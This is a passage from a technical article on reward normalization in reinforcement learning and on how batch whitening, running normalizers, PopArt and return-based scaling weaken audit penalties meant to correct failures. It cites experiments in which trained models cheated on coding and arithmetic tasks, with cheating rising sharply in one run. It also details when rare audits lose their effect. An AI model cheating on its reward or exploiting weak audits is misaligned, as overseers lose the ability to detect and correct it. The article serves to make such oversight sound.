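That is a good approximation for the normally distributed rewards in their proof, where the estimate varies by only about 2% from batch to batch at that size. But in the running example, a batch of 1,024 contains one spike on average. In 36% of batches the standard deviation is about 1, and in another 37% it is about 6.3. Reducing this variation to 2% would take about 500 spikes per batch, or roughly half a million outputs at p = 0.01.

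The bias itself disappears sooner. With batches of 51,200 outputs and about 51 spikes in each, the effective correction is −1.98. The limit that Hu and colleagues describe is therefore correct, but a trainer should use the expected number of spikes, Nfp, to judge whether a batch is close to it.

### The limit of very rare audits

As the audit rate p goes to zero, the expected whitened update approaches the update without audits. A batch without a spike gives exactly the unaudited update, and the probability that a batch has a spike is at most Nfp. Because whitened rewards are capped at √(N − 1), the contribution of batches with spikes to the average shrinks in proportion to p. Without whitening, the spike would grow in proportion to 1/p, which would exactly offset the rarity of these batches.

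When audits are so rare that a batch hardly ever contains two spikes, the size of the expected whitened correction per batch is approximately

Nfp × √(N − 1).

For N = 512 and p = 0.001, the formula gives 1.16, close to the 1.1 in the table. The formula doesn't contain D. At this audit rate, corrections of −0.2, −2 and −20 all give an expected whitened correction of about −1.1 per batch. So if audits have too little effect, a harsher penalty won't solve the problem. Even at p = 0.01, changing the correction from −2 to −20 only changes the effective correction from −0.31 to −0.33.

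Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found a close parallel in models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −λ and declining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Once the model answers so rarely that a group of G contains at most one answer, that answer's whitened reward is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. λ cancels, so training acts as though it were 1. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but whitening lowers this threshold to 50%. Che and colleagues computed the expected update by listing every possible group, and it matched their formula to three decimals for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9.

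For groups, Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far rare audits can move the expected update. Take a group of K outputs, of which h cheat, and audit each one independently at rate p. Compared with no auditing, the expected push on cheating changes by at most

2C(1 − (1 − p)^h) ≤ 2Chp, where C = √(h(K − h)(K − 1)/K³).

The bound holds for any reward given to a caught cheat, including one that grows as p falls. The argument is similar to the one for batches. Auditing changes the whitened rewards only if it catches something, and then the push can't change by more than 2C, because it always lies between −C and C.

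Li and colleagues work through a group of four cheats and four honest failures, using the rewards from their arithmetic puzzles. With whitening, the expected push on cheating is +0.468 without auditing and −0.468 with a full audit. Scaled audits at their rate of 0.28 give +0.016, so on average training still slightly favors cheating in this group. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, scaled audits and a full audit both give −0.25.

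Under the bound, this group's push can fall by at most 0.037, to +0.431, at an audit rate of 0.01. A direct calculation gives about +0.44. The bound is much looser for large batches. With 51 failures among 512 outputs and an audit rate of 0.001, it allows a change of up to 0.03, but the actual change in the running example is about 0.002.

### When a common divisor is harmless

Dividing all the rewards in a batch by one positive number changes the size of the update but not which outputs it favors, provided the rewards account for the whole update. The same is true of the expected update when the scale is constant or lagged. A scale computed from the same batch can change which outputs the expected update favors, because it in effect gives batches that contain corrections a lower learning rate than the rest.

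Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give the most developed defense of dividing by the standard deviation. For tasks that reward a correct answer with 1 and any other answer with 0, they prove that the variance of the reward on a prompt limits how sharply the objective for that prompt can curve. A sharply curved objective needs short steps, which dividing by the standard deviation provides. Their bound on the speed of convergence is better than the bound without division if the standard deviation within prompts averages less than 0.4. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different prompts don't interfere with each other.

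The analysis uses exact gradients and each prompt's true standard deviation, which depends on the policy and not on which outputs the trainer sampled. The running example would also be unbiased with the true standard deviation, because the divisor would be 6.4 in every batch.

The link between variance and curvature also does not hold for audit noise. Lowering the audit rate does not change the expected reward as a function of the model's parameters, so the curvature stays the same. But going from full auditing to a rate of 1% raises the true standard deviation from 1.17 to 6.4, and dividing by it makes steps about 5.5 times shorter. Shorter steps may still help against noise, but that justification is separate from curvature.

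*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) identifies another limit to this defense. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny bonus for accurate predictions can supply most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that variation up to the same size as in other groups.

Scaling each prompt's rewards separately also changes how much weight prompts have relative to each other. In the driving simulations of Tang and colleagues, almost 80% of groups contained no safety violation after pretraining, and their rewards differed mainly in lesser matters such as comfort. Dividing each group's rewards by their own standard deviation gave the rare groups with violations advantages about as large as those in the safe groups, so safety lost weight across groups even though rewards kept their proportions within each one.

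The reply fails even within a single batch if the loss contains terms that whitening doesn't affect. One is an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs. Another is a KL penalty that the trainer adds as a separate loss, as Hu and colleagues do in the version of REINFORCE++ that samples several outputs per prompt. Over many batches of the running example at p = 0.01, the weight of these terms relative to the proxy rises by a factor of about 1.6. With a constant scale, the trainer could correct for this once by changing the coefficient. With a same-batch scale, no single coefficient works, because in 60% of batches the factor is 1 and in the others it is about 9 or more.

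If the KL penalty is part of the reward, its absolute strength varies instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, whitening multiplies the KL term by 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of a prompt's outputs that succeed. The factor is 2 for a prompt with 50% success and about 10 for one with 1%, so it changes as the policy improves.

The balance between proxy and correction also shifts during training because the number of spikes depends on the failure rate. With batches of 512 and an audit rate of 0.01, the effective correction is about −0.89 when half of all outputs would fail, −0.31 when a tenth would, and −0.23 when one in a hundred would. The penalty for each failure weakens as failures become rarer, even though D is fixed. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale updates using a running estimate of gradient size. This largely cancels a constant scale,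 but not one that jumps from batch to batch.

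## How running normalizers absorb a spike

Batch whitening computes a new scale for every batch, so a spike severely affects its own batch but not the next. *Running normalization* instead estimates the standard deviation over past and current data. A spike usually changes this estimate less at first, but it also shrinks the rewards of later batches, for a time that depends on how the normalizer weights old data. The spike's own size after normalization depends largely on whether the code updates the scale before or after dividing by it.

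### Cumulative statistics and moving averages

*Cumulative statistics* give every value so far the same weight. Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments for reinforcement learning, keeps a mean m, a variance v and a count n. When k new values arrive with mean m′ and variance v′, it computes δ = m′ − m and then updates:

m ← m + δk/(n + k)

v ← [nv + kv′ + δ²nk/(n + k)]/(n + k)

n ← n + k.

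The last term in the variance accounts for the distance between the old and new means. The result is the variance of all the values together, although the code stores only the mean, variance and count. The mean starts at 0, the variance at 1 and the count at 0.0001, so these starting values have almost no weight once data arrive.

Language-model training uses cumulative statistics too. *DCPO* (2025) combines the rewards of the current group of outputs with those from all earlier iterations, updating the totals from stored means and variances instead of the original rewards.

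*Exponential moving averages* gradually forget old data. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, track the mean μ and the mean square ν of a stream of values Y:

μₜ = (1 − β)μₜ₋₁ + βYₜ

νₜ = (1 − β)νₜ₋₁ + βYₜ²

σₜ² = νₜ − μₜ².

The newest value gets weight β, and every older value loses a fraction β of its weight at each update. The average therefore reflects roughly the last 1/β values. If β is set to 1/t at step t, these formulas give the cumulative statistics.

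The choice between the two families is mostly a matter of judgment. *K-Score* (2026) criticizes running statistics as heuristic, especially when the reward distribution changes during training. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy observations.

### VecNormalize line by line

Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* contains VecNormalize, a wrapper that rescales rewards from several environments running in parallel. At each training step it does the following:

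1. Multiply each environment's accumulator by the discount γ (0.99 by default) and add the new reward.
2. Update the running mean and variance with the accumulators.
3. Divide the new reward by √(v + 10⁻⁸), without subtracting a mean.
4. Clip the result to between −10 and 10.
5. Set the accumulator to zero wherever an episode has ended.

The scale therefore comes from discounted sums of rewards, although the code divides single rewards by it. Ideally these would be sums of future rewards, which are what a value model predicts. Future rewards aren't available yet, so the code uses past ones, on the assumption that their sums have a similar spread.

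Gymnasium has a similar wrapper that also updates before dividing, but it doesn't clip and it handles the end of an episode differently. If environments restart on the step after an episode ends, the wrapper drops the earlier rewards from the accumulator but carries the last one into the next episode. Suppose each output has 50 tokens, with a reward of standard deviation 1 on the last token and zero on the others. Stable-Baselines3 then ends up dividing rewards by 0.14 and Gymnasium by about 0.80, so the same rewards come out 5.6 times smaller in Gymnasium.

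The normalizer doesn't subtract the mean because doing so can change which behavior earns the most reward. If an agent earns 1 point for every step it survives, subtracting a mean of 1 leaves it no reward for surviving. When episodes vary in length, subtracting a constant from every step's reward penalizes or favors long episodes, much as whitening the token rewards and adding their mean back made long summaries less attractive. When each output gets only one reward, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient.

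lagom, a smaller library, gives this change in the reward's shape as its reason for only dividing. A comment in the code of Tianshou, another library, reports that subtracting the mean slightly hurt performance on simulated robots, but the developers were not confident of this and had no explanation.

### Episode length and the clip

If the rewards at different steps are independent with variance V, the accumulator after k steps has variance

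V(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) = V(1 − γ²ᵏ)/(1 − γ²).

For γ = 0.99, the accumulator's variance approaches 50.25V in long episodes, which makes the scale about 7.1 times the standard deviation of a single reward. In one-step episodes the accumulator contains only the current reward, so the scale equals that standard deviation. Episode length therefore changes the absolute size of the normalized rewards, but a spike remains 200 times as large as an ordinary difference of 1 because all rewards share the same divisor.

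The clip breaks this proportion because its limit of 10 applies after the division. The next table uses the running example's audit-scaled rewards and assumes that training has lasted long enough for the scale to settle. In the second and third rows, each step receives an independent audit-scaled reward.

| Where rewards occur | Long-run scale | Spike before the clip | Spike after the clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
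| One-step episodes | 6.4 | −31 | −10 |
| Every step of a 50-step episode | 28 | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| Every step of a 1,000-step episode | 44 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Last token of a 50-token output | 0.91 | −221 | −10 |

In one-step episodes, the clip cuts the spike to about a third, which turns the correction of −2 into an effective correction of about −0.64. When only the last of 50 tokens has a reward, the many zeros make the scale small, and the clip reduces the effective correction to about −0.09. Before the first spike, the scale is still 0.14, so the clip would also affect ordinary proxy rewards beyond ±1.4, which are about 16% of them. The clip is therefore the first thing to check when using VecNormalize with audits, since it can remove most of the correction even when the scale is well estimated.

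### The first spike

Suppose a cumulative normalizer processes one-step outputs one at a time. The proxy rewards have variance 1, and one of the first n outputs receives a spike of −200. The variance is then about

1 + 200²(n − 1)/n².

This is the batch whitening formula with the number of outputs so far in place of the batch size. The scale jumps from 1 to about 20 if the spike arrives as the 100th output, and from 1 to 6.4 if it arrives as the 1,000th.

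| Outputs so far, one of them a spike | Scale | Contrast kept | Spike arriving now, update first | Spike arriving now, update afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19.9 | 5% | −10 | −200 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 16% | −31 | −200 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 45% | −89 | −200 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 85% | −169 | −200 |

A cumulative variance doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the table also shows how an early spike fades. If a spike occurs at output 100 and no other spike occurs, the scale falls to 6.4 by output 1,000 and to 2.2 by output 10,000. It comes within 10% of its old value only after about 190,000 outputs.

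A moving average with β = 0.01 also jumps to about 20 when the first spike arrives, because the spike again has a weight of one in a hundred. But that weight then shrinks by 1% with each further output, so the scale is back within 10% of its old value after about 750 outputs.

In the running example, a spike occurs once per 1,000 outputs on average, so the cumulative scale settles near 6.4, the standard deviation of the whole reward distribution, and never returns to 1. The moving-average scale jumps to about 20 at each spike and usually falls most of the way back to 1 before the next one. The cumulative normalizer therefore keeps about 16% of the ordinary contrast all the time, while the moving average keeps 64% on average but only about 5% right after a spike.

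In long episodes, the spike also stays in VecNormalize's accumulator and shrinks by only 1% per step. With a single environment and a spike at step 100, the scale rises immediately to about 20 and then to about 75 over the next 50 steps, even though every later reward is ordinary.

Normalization can greatly enlarge the first reward even without an audit. With a single environment, the first update has only one value and a starting count of 0.0001, so the variance is tiny and a first reward of 1 becomes about 71. Stable-Baselines3 clips this to 10, Gymnasium returns it unclipped, and lagom leaves the first reward unscaled. With hundreds of parallel environments, the first update already contains hundreds of values.

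### Updating before or after dividing

Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium both add the current reward to the statistics before they divide. A spike therefore raises its own divisor, which protects the policy from a sudden huge step but also weakens the correction. Tianshou's A2C code, which trains a policy and a value model together, instead divides the value model's targets by the old scale and then updates the statistics. This lagged scale preserves the expected direction of a step but leaves a first spike at −200.

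Tianshou also leaves the policy's advantages in their original units, so its running scale affects only what the value model learns. A spike therefore enters the policy gradient at full size regardless of the order.

For cumulative statistics, the order matters less as data accumulate. After 100,000 outputs and about 100 spikes, one more spike raises the scale only from 6.40 to 6.43. For a moving average, the order always matters because the newest value's weight stays at β throughout training.

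The next table compares the methods on the running example, with one reward per output and no clipping. An effective correction of −2 is unbiased. The moving averages update after every output.

| Normalizer | Typical spike after division | Average contrast kept | Effective correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch whitening, 512 outputs | −22 | 64% | −0.31 |
| Moving average, β = 0.01, update first | −10 | 64% | −0.15 |
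| Moving average, β = 0.01, update afterwards | −128 on average, at most −200 | 64% | −2 |
| Cumulative, update first, after 100,000 outputs | −31 | 16% | −2.0 |

A short-memory normalizer that updates its statistics before normalizing is thus even more biased than whitening a batch of 512. The cumulative normalizer keeps rewards in the right proportion to each other but shrinks them all by a factor of 6.4. A higher learning rate can compensate once the scale has settled.

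Some of these libraries also allow a constant scale. lagom accepts a fixed variance in place of the running one, and Gymnasium has a switch that freezes the statistics. A trainer who knows D and p and has a rough estimate of the failure rate could calculate the variance (about 41) in advance and fix it at that value.

### PopArt

Changing a running scale also causes a problem when a value model predicts normalized rewards. The code converts each prediction back to the original units by multiplying it by σ and adding μ. If a spike raises σ from 1 to 20, a prediction of 1 becomes roughly 20, even though the outputs it describes have not changed.

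van Hasselt and colleagues solved this with PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". They developed it for agents that learned Atari games by predicting future scores. Earlier agents had clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so that in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost worth up to 1,600 points counted the same as a pellet.

PopArt needs a value model that ends in a linear layer. Its prediction in original units is

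f(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b) + μ,

where h(x) is the output of the layers below. For each new target, PopArt takes these steps:

1. Update μ, ν and σ with the moving averages given above.
2. Replace w by (σ_old/σ_new)w.
3. Replace b by (σ_old·b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new.
4. Normalize the target with the new μ and σ, and take a gradient step toward it.

When we substitute the new w and b into f, σ_new and μ_new cancel, so every prediction stays exactly the same through steps 1 to 3. Suppose the scale is 1, the mean is 0 and β is 0.01. A spike of −200 moves the scale to 19.9 and the mean to −2. Without the correction, a prediction of 1 would become 17.9. The correction changes the network's normalized output from 1 to 3/19.9 ≈ 0.15, which converts back to 0.15 × 19.9 − 2 ≈ 1.

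Because PopArt updates the statistics first, it can bound the normalized target. The update formulas give

Yₜ − μₜ = (1 − β)(Yₜ − μₜ₋₁)

σₜ² = (1 − β)[σₜ₋₁² + β(Yₜ − μₜ₋₁)²].

Dividing the square of the first expression by the second, and dropping σₜ₋₁² from the denominator, gives

|Yₜ − μₜ|/σₜ ≤ √((1 − β)/β).

The bound holds for any distribution of targets and is about 100 for β = 0.0001 and 9.9 for β = 0.01. The cap on batch whitening follows from the same inequality. A value with weight w in the statistics can lie at most √((1 − w)/w) standard deviations from the mean. Each value in a batch of N outputs has weight 1/N, which gives the √(N − 1) that Chen and colleagues derive for a single outlier. PopArt with β = 1/512 therefore has the same cap as a batch of 512, which is 22.6.

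van Hasselt and colleagues also give a version for minibatches, in which μ and ν move toward the batch's mean and mean square. A single value in a batch of 512 then has weight β/512. With β = 0.01 the cap rises to about 226, and one spike in the running example raises the scale only from 1 to 1.33. The spike comes out at about −150.

Increasing β lowers the cap but distorts ordinary targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that normalizing with β = 0.5 put all normally distributed targets between −1 and 1 but made their distribution far from normal. Using β = 0.1 and multiplying the normalized targets by 1/3 gave the same bound and kept the distribution approximately normal.

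The bound limits only part of the learning step. The paper proves that PopArt with plain gradient descent makes the same predictions as ordinary training that divides the updates to all layers below the last by σ². The last layer's update still uses the full error in original units. With a step size of 0.003, an error of 200 moves the constant term of the prediction by about 0.6 for every input.

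Their test of rare large targets closely resembles the running example. A small network learned to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into their values, but every 1,000th sample was the number 65,535. That target lies about 220 standard deviations above the mean of the others. In the running example, a spike lies 200 standard deviations below the mean and also occurs once per 1,000 outputs on average. They compared three methods over 5,000 samples, repeated the experiment 50 times and tuned the step sizes separately for each method.

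| Method | Best step size | Best β | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No normalization | 10⁻³·⁵ | none | Hardly any progress between large targets |
| Normalization without preserving outputs | 10⁻²·⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | Faster learning, but high error after each large target |
| PopArt | 10⁻²·⁵ | 10⁻⁰·⁵ | Much lower error than the other two |

PopArt's best β was about 0.32, which caps normalized targets at 1.5. The cap is harmless in this test because the large target always comes with the same input, so the network can learn to expect it. The value model can't learn to expect an audit spike, because nothing in an output indicates whether the trainer will audit it, so at best it can predict the average. If the policy gradient used rewards normalized in this way, a caught failure would count for little more than an ordinary bad output, which would remove nearly all of the inverse-probability correction.

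PopArt without reward clipping did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median score hardly changed (+0.4%), while the mean rose by 34%. The agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man but did worse on some other games, partly because pursuing large rewards was a poor strategy for a shortsighted agent.

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on different reward scales by training A2C with and without it on Catch, a simple game, with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play, and each result combines 12 runs.

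| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

In Luo's experiments, PopArt restored learning when rewards were too large but not when they were too small. This result supports using PopArt when the reward units are unknown and possibly huge, but it is weak evidence about audits. Luo multiplied every reward by the same number, so one divisor could suit them all. With rare spikes, no single divisor suits both the spikes and the ordinary rewards.

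### Return-based scaling

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, proposed a cumulative alternative to PopArt. It leaves the value model's predictions in their original units and divides its errors instead. Each error is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step, minus the prediction for the current one. The method estimates the typical size of these errors early in training, before the value model has learned much, as

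σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)E[G²],

where R is the reward at one step and G is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from that step on. The discount γ varies because it is zero at the last step of an episode. All three statistics come from all the data the agent has ever seen.

This formula makes sparse rewards larger. If an agent earns 1 point every 100 steps and nothing otherwise, and episodes are long enough for the second term to be negligible, σ is about 0.1 and the reward becomes 10. More generally, an isolated reward that occurs with probability q per step is scaled to about 1/√q, whatever its original size. This helps when the rare reward is the only one, but with audits, ordinary rewards are divided by the same σ and shrink.

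With one reward per output, γ is always zero and the formula reduces to the cumulative standard deviation, which settles at 6.4 in the running example. If the reward comes on the last of 50 tokens and γ is otherwise 1, the scale is about 1.27 with audits and 0.20 without. The ratio is 6.4 again, so accounting for returns doesn't stop audits from shrinking the ordinary signal.

Schaul and colleagues stress that an unusually large reward must enter the statistics before the agent learns from it, since the update could otherwise be enormous. In a distributed system, a reward can reach the learner before it reaches the running statistics. They therefore divide by the largest of the running σ, the noise in the untrained value model (typically about 0.01), and σ computed on the current batch. They expect the batch σ to matter rarely.

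With rare audits, the safeguard would take effect in the 40% of batches that contain a spike, because a batch of 512 with one spike has a standard deviation of 8.9, above the long-run 6.4. If the policy's rewards used the same divisor, the effective correction would be about −1.4. This is much closer to −2 than batch whitening gets, but the safeguard brings back some of the bias that long memory had removed.

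In tests on 57 Atari games, with one run per game, return-based scaling made little difference to an agent with a single value function, probably because the Adam optimizer already compensated for the scale. It helped a lot when one network learned ten value functions with different discounts and reward clipping, each with its own scale.

One of these games, Asterix, has a natural spike in its rewards. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale made large jumps during training and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling kept both the errors and the learning stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute the difference to PopArt's short memory, but the two methods also differ in what they normalize, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It still shows that PopArt's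 cap on normalized targets isn't enough to keep training stable after a rare, very large reward.

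## How running statistics lag when audit results change

A long memory keeps a single spike from moving the running scale far, but it also makes the scale slow to follow real changes. The scale reflects the failure rates of past batches, while training keeps changing the policy and how often it fails. This *lag* affects every running normalizer, whether it updates its statistics before or after dividing, and can last for thousands of batches.

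The usual guarantee for running statistics assumes that rewards are stationary, meaning that their distribution never changes, so it doesn't apply when audit results change. *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), a paper on training a system to write code for AI chips, proves that a cumulative mean and standard deviation converge to the true values under this assumption. Gymnasium's wrapper won't scale rewards correctly if the policy changed recently, according to its documentation.

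Failure rates can change within a few batches. In Li and colleagues' coding task, audits with a fixed penalty cut the share of cheating outputs from about 24% to near zero within ten steps. In another run, with fewer audits and a heavier penalty, cheating rose from 10% to 45% within ten steps of resuming training. The penalties were not inversely proportional to the audit probability, so failure rates may change faster or slower with rewards that are.

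### How long cumulative statistics take

Suppose the failure rate in the running example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and stays there. The variance of the audit-scaled reward drops from 41 to 5, so the right scale falls from 6.4 to 2.24. If a cumulative normalizer has seen n outputs before the change and m outputs since, its variance is on average

(41n + 5m)/(n + m),

apart from a tiny term for the shift in the mean. To come within 10% of the new scale, it has to reach 2.46, which is a variance of 6.05. Solving for m gives about 33n, so the normalizer needs 33 times as many outputs as it saw before the change. If the failure rate instead rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the scale has to reach 5.76, or a variance of 33.2, and this takes only 3.6n.

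| New outputs, as a multiple of old ones | Scale after the fall (right value 2.24) | Ordinary signal, share of proper size | Scale after the rise (right value 6.4) | Ordinary signal, share of proper size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4 | 35% | 2.24 | 286% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 47% | 4.8 | 133% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 60% | 5.7 | 113% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 76% | 6.1 | 105% |
| 33 | 2.5 | 91% | 6.3 | 101% |

The normalizer takes longer to adjust to a fall in scale than to a rise because it averages variances, and a 10% tolerance allows less error when the scale is small. In both directions, the variance starts 36 away from its new value. After a fall, it has to come within about 1 of that value, so the old data can keep only 2.9% of the weight. After a rise, it only has to come within about 8, so the old data can keep 22%. A few old spikes left in the average therefore distort the estimate much more than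 a few old quiet batches do.

Li and colleagues started their coding runs from a model already trained for 80 steps and trained it for 40 more. If a cumulative normalizer had been running for 80 batches when the fall in our example occurred, it would need about 2,700 more batches to bring its scale within 10% of the new value. After 40 batches, its scale would still be about 5.4.

### How long moving averages take

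A moving average forgets old data at a fixed rate, so the delay doesn't depend on how long training has already lasted. Suppose the normalizer updates its statistics once per batch and gives the newest batch weight β. (The moving averages in the earlier comparison of normalizers updated after every output.) After k batches, the old data have weight (1 − β)ᵏ, and the expected variance after the fall is

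5 + 36(1 − β)ᵏ.

After a fall, the weight on old data must drop to 2.9%, which takes about 3.5/β batches. After a rise, it must drop only to 22%, which takes about 1.5/β. With β = 0.01, the scale needs about 350 batches to follow the fall and about 150 to follow the rise. Following the fall takes about 2.3 times as long as following the rise, compared with nine times as long for a cumulative average, because the weight on old data decays exponentially rather than in proportion to 1/(n + m).

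A larger β shortens both delays, so it's tempting to make it as large as possible. The cost is noise.

### The trade-off between noise and delay

Almost all of the variance comes from spikes, and a batch without a spike says very little about how large the scale should be. If the memory contains K spikes, K varies by about √K by chance, so the estimated variance has a relative error of about 1/√K. A relative error of e therefore takes about 1/e² spikes. A batch contains Npf spikes on average, which makes the required memory

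1/(e²Npf) batches.

For a 10% error in the variance, which is a 5% error in the scale, the normalizer must average over about 100 spikes. In the running example, this takes 195 batches at a failure rate of 0.1. At a failure rate of 0.01, 100 spikes take 1,950 batches, but about 1,250 are enough because the proxy rewards supply a fifth of the variance and add little to the error.

These figures apply when every batch in the average has the same weight. A moving average weights batches unevenly, but its noise matches that of an equal-weight average over about 2/β batches. The following table uses this equivalence and includes the proxy's share of the variance.

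| Weight of newest batch, β | Error in variance at f = 0.1 | Error in variance at f = 0.01 | Batches to follow the fall | Batches to follow the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 31% | 81% | 34 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 25% | 350 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 8% | 3,500 | 1,500 |

None of the normalizers in the table is both fast and accurate. One that adjusts to the fall in variance within 34 batches then has an error of 81%, and one that measures the new variance to within 8% takes 3,500 batches to adjust. A successful policy makes this harder, because rarer failures produce fewer spikes from which to estimate the variance.

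Noticing a change is much easier than measuring the new scale. At a failure rate of 0.1, six batches in a row without a spike occur less than 5% of the time, so seeing them suggests that failures have become rarer. But the same six batches fit failure rates of 0.01 and 0.001 about equally well, for which the right scales are 2.24 and 1.18.

If the failure rate drifts gradually, there is a best compromise. *K-Score* gives a formula for a quantity that moves by random steps of variance Q and that we observe with noise of variance R. When Q is much smaller than R, the best estimate has an error variance of about √(QR). We can apply this to the part of the variance that comes from spikes. One batch measures it with a relative noise variance of 1/(Npf). If the failure rate drifts by a fraction d of itself per batch, Q is d², and the smallest possible relative error is

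√d/(Npf)^¼.

With a drift of 1% per batch, the error is 12% at a failure rate of 0.1, with a memory of about 140 batches, and 21% at a failure rate of 0.01, with a memory of about 440 batches. The error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the audit rate, so auditing 16 times as often only halves it.

K-Score applies the filter to the average reward and divides by the filter's uncertainty about that average. If Q and R are fixed, this uncertainty doesn't depend on the rewards, so the divisor settles at a constant regardless of spikes or changes in the failure rate. This removes the lag, but only because the divisor no longer tracks the spread of the rewards.

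Designers of normalizers have chosen both sides of the trade-off. Schaul and colleagues called their use of all past data a conservative choice and left faster tracking to future work. *NASDAQ* (2026), which normalizes an agent's observations instead of its rewards, uses a moving average so that the statistics can follow shifts during training. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) trains robots to use tools without wearing them out, and rescales rewards between bounds taken from recent outcomes. It smooths these bounds with a moving average because abrupt changes can destabilize learning. None of these methods handled a signal that arrives about once every two batches, or once every twenty when failures are rare.

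### What a stale scale does to training

When behavior improves, a stale high scale slows further learning. Just after the fall from 0.1 to 0.01, the normalizer divides by 6.4 when it should divide by 2.24, which shrinks both the ordinary proxy signals and the corrections for the remaining failures to about a third of their proper size. With cumulative statistics, training can stay slow for the rest of the run. Someone watching the training curves could easily mistake this slowdown for a sign that the policy has reached its limit.

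When failures surge, the running scale is still too low, so all rewards are too large in magnitude. A spike is normalized to −89 instead of −31, and about 40% of batches contain at least one spike, compared with 5% before the surge. The corrections push against the failures 2.9 times as strongly as they would with the right scale, which may help stop the surge. But the noise grows by the same factor, so the policy takes large steps in directions that depend mostly on which failures the audits happened to catch. If there were no failures before the surge, the scale is near 1 and the first spikes are close to −200.

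In both cases, a lagged scale keeps the expected step in the right direction, however old its statistics are, so staleness by itself changes only the step's expected length. Including the current batch in the scale adds a small bias, which grows with β.

Other parts of the training code can still change the direction, such as a KL penalty or entropy bonus that the trainer adds as a separate loss term. The weight of this term relative to the rewards is 2.9 times its intended value after the fall and about a third of it after the surge. In the surge, the penalty is therefore relatively weakest when the reward-driven steps are longest.

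Another is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is just high enough to let through a batch with one spike when the scale is 6.4. With a stale scale of 2.24, clipping shortens that batch's gradient to 35% of its length and leaves batches without a spike unchanged. If different outputs have nearly perpendicular scores of equal length, the effective correction shrinks from about −1.8 to about −0.8. Clipping then acts much like batch whitening, because it gives less weight to the batches in which an audit caught something.

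The Adam optimizer offsets part of the lag by compensating for slow drift in the reward scale, but its own estimate of gradient size also takes time to adjust.

Direct evidence on stale reward statistics is scarce, though one experiment by Luo comes close. Luo studied Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that carries an internal memory from one update to the next. The experiment took memories from agents trained on the game Catch with very large or very small rewards and gave them to new agents. When the new agent's rewards were a thousandth of normal size, a memory from equally small rewards led to a score of 0.90, and one from huge rewards led to 0.53. When Luo also stopped the memory from adapting, the first score was 0.93 and the second fell to 0.02. When the new agent's rewards were huge, freezing a mismatched memory did practically no additional harm. Disco103's memory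 is a neural network state and not a standard deviation, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a history of much larger rewards does the most damage when the memory can't adapt.

### When the trainer changes the audit rate

Changing the audit rate changes the correct scale even if the policy's behavior stays the same. The variance from spikes is roughly fD²/p, so raising p tenfold reduces it as much as cutting failures tenfold. The next table shows the first batches after each change, while the scale is still at its old value of 6.4.

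| Change at f = 0.1 | Right scale | Ordinary signal, share of proper size | Spike with stale scale | Spike with right scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p raised from 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.23 | 35% | −3.1 | −9.0 |
| p cut from 0.01 to 0.001 | 20.0 | 313% | −312 | −100 |

A normalizer can recover from the two changes at different speeds. At p = 0.1, a batch contains about five spikes, so about 20 batches are enough to measure the variance to within 10%. At p = 0.001, this takes 1,950 batches, because only about one batch in twenty contains a spike. Cutting the audit rate to save money therefore makes the spikes larger and their size slower to estimate. Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates causes smaller shifts of this kind, because the average rate behind each spike changes whenever the mix of these outputs changes.

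This part of the lag is avoidable because p is known. The code can track the variance of the proxy rewards and the average squared correction separately, instead of tracking the variance of the rewards directly. Each audited output contributes (Y − W)²/p to the average, using the audit rate at the time, and unaudited outputs contribute zero. The average estimates fD², which is 0.4 in the running example and doesn't depend on the audit rate. Dividing it by the current p and adding the variance of the proxy gives 41 at p = 0.01 and 401 at p = 0.001 (ignoring the small squared mean), so the scale adjusts as soon as p changes. The lag after a change in the failure rate remains, because the code can detect that change only from spikes.

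Whitening each batch separately would also avoid lag but would introduce the bias described earlier. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that normalizing returns within each training epoch cancels any change that multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. This result doesn't cover a change in the audit rate, which multiplies the corrections but not the proxy rewards.

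### Stored reward statistics in language-model training

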